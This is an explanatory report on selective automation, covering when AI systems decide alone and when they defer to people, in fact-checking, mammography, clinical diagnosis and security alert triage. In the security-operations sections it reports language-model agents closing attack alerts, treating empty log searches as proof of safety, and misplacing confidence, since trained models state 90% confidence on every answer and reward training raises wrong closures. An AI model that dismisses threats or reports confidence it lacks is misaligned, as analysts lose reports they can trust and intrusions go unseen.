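| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide unaided | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
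| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective automation was more accurate than people with advice and took less than half their time. It also beat full automation, so people were still useful. But showing them the AI's probability on the remaining statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In a 2023 version of the chest X-ray paper, the researchers similarly concluded that the best arrangement gives most cases to either the radiologist or the software, and rarely to both.

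People did worse than the AI on clear cases mainly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would add 0.1. They suggest that professionals such as radiologists may have the opposite problem, knowing their own ability but distrusting outside advice.

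They also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. The best arrangement would leave 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people decided every statement with Sol's advice, accuracy would be only 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

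The finding that advice adds almost nothing covers only advice given as a probability. Once the machine has decided the cases where its confidence is high, the remaining probabilities are all fairly close to 50%. A mark on a scan or an extract from a log can be useful even in those cases.

The rule also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which would be dangerous in cancer screening. A mammogram with a 5% chance of cancer is a "clear" negative by this rule, yet a radiologist should recall the woman if a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless recall. The method can use costs instead of accuracy. Suppose radiologists reading low-scoring mammograms find 70% of the cancers and needlessly recall 1% of the women, and count each needless recall as 1 and each miss as 50:

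| Women with cancer | Cost per 10,000 women, cleared automatically | Cost per 10,000 women, read by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 115 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 250 |

The two costs are equal at about 1 in 3,500. The earlier estimate for women in MASAI whose images went to one radiologist was about 1 in 1,100. On these assumptions, only a narrower group with even lower scores would qualify for automatic clearance, although counting the radiologists' time would widen that group.

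### How a deferral system learns when to hand over

A deferral system learns from past cases when to use the machine's verdict and when to ask a person. CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023, is an early medical example. Its developers collect three facts about each past case: the diagnostic software's score, the clinicians' verdict and the eventual diagnosis. CoDoC compares how often the software and the clinicians were right at each level of the score. If the score of a new case falls in a range where the software was right more often, the software decides; otherwise the clinicians do. CoDoC never analyses the image, so a hospital could add it to diagnostic software it already has.

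On old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading, with the same share of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. But the clinicians in those records were reading every case. Agarwal and colleagues criticise such methods for assuming that people's beliefs and effort stay the same when software decides some of the cases. Radiologists who know that every mammogram on their list is doubtful may recall women more readily, which would find more cancers and cause more false alarms.

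A milder version also uses the clinician's confidence. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises Pranav Rajpurkar's proposal, based on the chest X-ray experiment, to show the software's output only in certain cases. When the clinician was uncertain and the software confident, seeing the software's output cut errors by 10 percentage points. This approach saves little reading time, since the clinician has to form a view first.

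Screening for diabetic eye disease is a precedent for letting the machine decide alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which analyses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the images. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. In a trial of 900 people, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others. The task is unusually suitable because it involves one disease and one kind of image, and yearly screening gives another chance to catch a missed case.

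### The claim that AI alone will beat physicians with AI

Selective automation still gives people the hard cases. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in JAMA, arguing that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians, even those who use AI, at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They exclude radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

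Proponents of letting AI decide alone argue that it already does better than physicians on many tests. When AI alone is better, they say, adding a person tends to make the results worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found across 106 experiments. They also argue that the gap between AI and physicians will grow, because models are improving while physicians who rely on them may lose skill.

For the first step, Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites 159 simulated consultations in which Google's AMIE system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians did so in 37%. It also cites a trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under usual care. The difference is large, but the trial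 had only 32 patients, and adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than running a clinic.

The second step depends on how people and the model work together. In the trial of GPT-4 as a collaborator, physicians who saw its diagnoses before making their own scored almost as high as the model alone. A better design can therefore nearly eliminate the loss, but the physicians still added nothing measurable to the score.

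Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a pooled analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. They still rely on the earlier trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it. They have some reason to treat the two differently, since if an old model beat physicians, its successors probably do too, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about later ones. A more serious weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

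#### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

The best-known result of this kind appeared two months later. In Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

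The complex cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or physician starts with a short summary and must ask another model for each further detail. This is harder than reading a complete case, because asking for the wrong tests wastes money and can lead to the wrong answer. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, and general physicians did in 36%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the physicians could consult references, that the system's tests cost a third to a half as much as theirs, and that much of the gain came from the underlying models.

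An earlier evaluation cited by Emanuel and colleagues found that the system had a roughly fourfold advantage over physicians working without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In the new study, where physicians could use references, the advantage was about 2.3-fold. The cases and models also differed, so references may not explain the whole change, but comparing a machine with an isolated physician clearly overstates the machine's advantage. The new study still left out specialists, who would normally handle such cases.

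All of these cases also involve a striking diagnosis, which most clinic patients don't have. A system that is good at recognising rare diseases could order needless tests for people with minor complaints. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on a separate set of emergency cases, 1.7 times the physicians' rate. This reduces the worry that it can only solve diagnostic puzzles. But these cases were also simulated, so no patient could forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

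#### Replies from physicians

Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that better scores on one step of care don't guarantee healthier patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model improved documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The system advised clinicians, so the trial didn't test AI acting alone, but it shows why patient outcomes need to be measured separately.

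John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop, and gave the example of an emergency patient with chest pain (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The example is persuasive for urgent care that needs examination and treatment on the spot, but it has little bearing on renewing a prescription or clearing a retinal photograph.

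### Language models that close security alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested automatic closure more directly in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave language-model agents 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. The agents could search the logs before closing an alert or passing it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the agents' reasoning, and with every one the agents missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

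The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some. Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. In one approach, the review changed 95 decisions, 79 of which had been right.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search has been thorough. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The model was GPT-4.1, from 2025, so the improvement came from the procedure.

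The 3.1% figure warrants caution because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. An analyst who knew this could have caught 98% of the attack alerts by escalating everything from those two rules. The new design also missed four of the five alerts from the rarer stages of the attack, but in a second recorded scenario it caught 19 of 20.

Three of its seven misses came from log lines that were identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number. Only outside information, such as a user's role or a maintenance schedule, could have told them apart. Selective automation can in principle account for this knowledge, because V(x) includes whatever people know. But V(x) is an average, so if analysts are usually no better than the software on alerts that look clear, the software will close them all, including the few on which an analyst knew something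 decisive.

#### Limiting what the model may close

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Two of Google's Gemini models each reviewed alerts that earlier software had produced. They closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. Some attacks raised several alerts, so a slightly smaller share of attacks disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue, 12 to 17 of the 39 that the earlier software had detected.

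Canale then used fixed rules to limit which alerts the model could close. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model may close any other alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. Canale also added better software to combine signals before they reach the model. Over three simulated periods, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would see 102 of these regardless of the model's conclusion. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it lost 4 of 23. The rules clearly help, but they can't guarantee that the model loses no attacks.

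Unfamiliar attacks are the harder problem. The complete system detected 88% of attacks whose types its rules had been tuned on and 17% of the others. Most of that gap arises before anything reaches the language model, but the models also do worse on unfamiliar attacks. A small model that Canale trained to review alerts wrongly closed 11% of the alerts from familiar attacks and 36% of those from new types. Further training with rewards raised the error rate on new types to between 43% and 86%.

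The rewards may explain the increase. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack, while sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If p is the probability of an attack, closing pays when

(1 − p) − p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

This is the threshold formula from earlier, with a missed attack counted as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few companies would choose. Canale treats the explanation as a hypothesis, and raising the penalty gave mixed results.

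Stated confidence was no safeguard here, because the trained models gave 90% on every answer. The same study included a different kind of software, which scores program files for malware. It rated 18% of harmless programs built with tools absent from its training data as almost certainly malware, with scores above 0.999. Recalibrating the scores against past outcomes helps if conditions change slowly, but an attacker can change methods overnight.

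### Who answers, and who stays in practice

Someone also has to answer for a wrong decision. Epocrates notes that American regulation and liability assume a supervising clinician, and that payment systems have no category for care without one. The eye test is a partial exception. It has had its own American billing code since 2021, and its maker has said it accepts liability for results when clinics use it as intended. These arrangements can change, and requiring a signature doesn't always make anyone truly accountable. A radiologist who signs thousands of software-cleared scans without time to look at them takes the blame but has no real control, while a vendor that accepts liability for a specific use can at least correct the software.

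Loss of practice is harder to assess. The colonoscopy studies gave mixed results, and the doctors in them still saw every patient, with software as an aid. None of the studies discussed here followed people who see only the cases that software can't settle. Such people might get better at those cases, but trainees also need clear cases to learn what normal looks like, and a hospital needs staff who can read everything if the software fails. A programme could mix a random sample of clear cases, unmarked, into the ones it sends to people, which would preserve some practice and also check the software.

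### Automating only what can be undone

One possible compromise is to let software act alone only when someone can reverse the action. For example, an analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, while a person reviewing every alert stopped 32 in 28.7 minutes. About 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity. A security operations center could combine the two approaches, so that software isolates devices in the clearest cases and analysts review the rest. At Capita, even if the software had isolated a device by mistake, one employee would probably have lost only a few hours of work.

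Anyone can reopen a closed alert because the logs remain, but nobody has a reason to reopen one they believe is harmless, and an intruder can keep working in the meantime. A cancer missed on a mammogram may likewise go unnoticed until the next scheduled screening two years later. The test for letting the machine decide alone should therefore be whether someone is likely to discover a mistake before it does serious harm.

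By that test, software could often recall a patient, isolate a laptop or move a scan up the worklist by itself, but could seldom clear a case. Yet most of the work saved comes from clearing cases. In Microsoft's email trial, most of the gain came from emails that analysts no longer had to open.

In some settings, a case that the machine wrongly clears can still be caught later. Diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly and patients return every year, and a wrong insulin dose soon affects the next blood sugar readings. A security operations center can also reopen closed alerts whenever a new one concerns the same account. Canale's best result depended on a similar second chance to catch mistakes. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed parts of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that reached an analyst.
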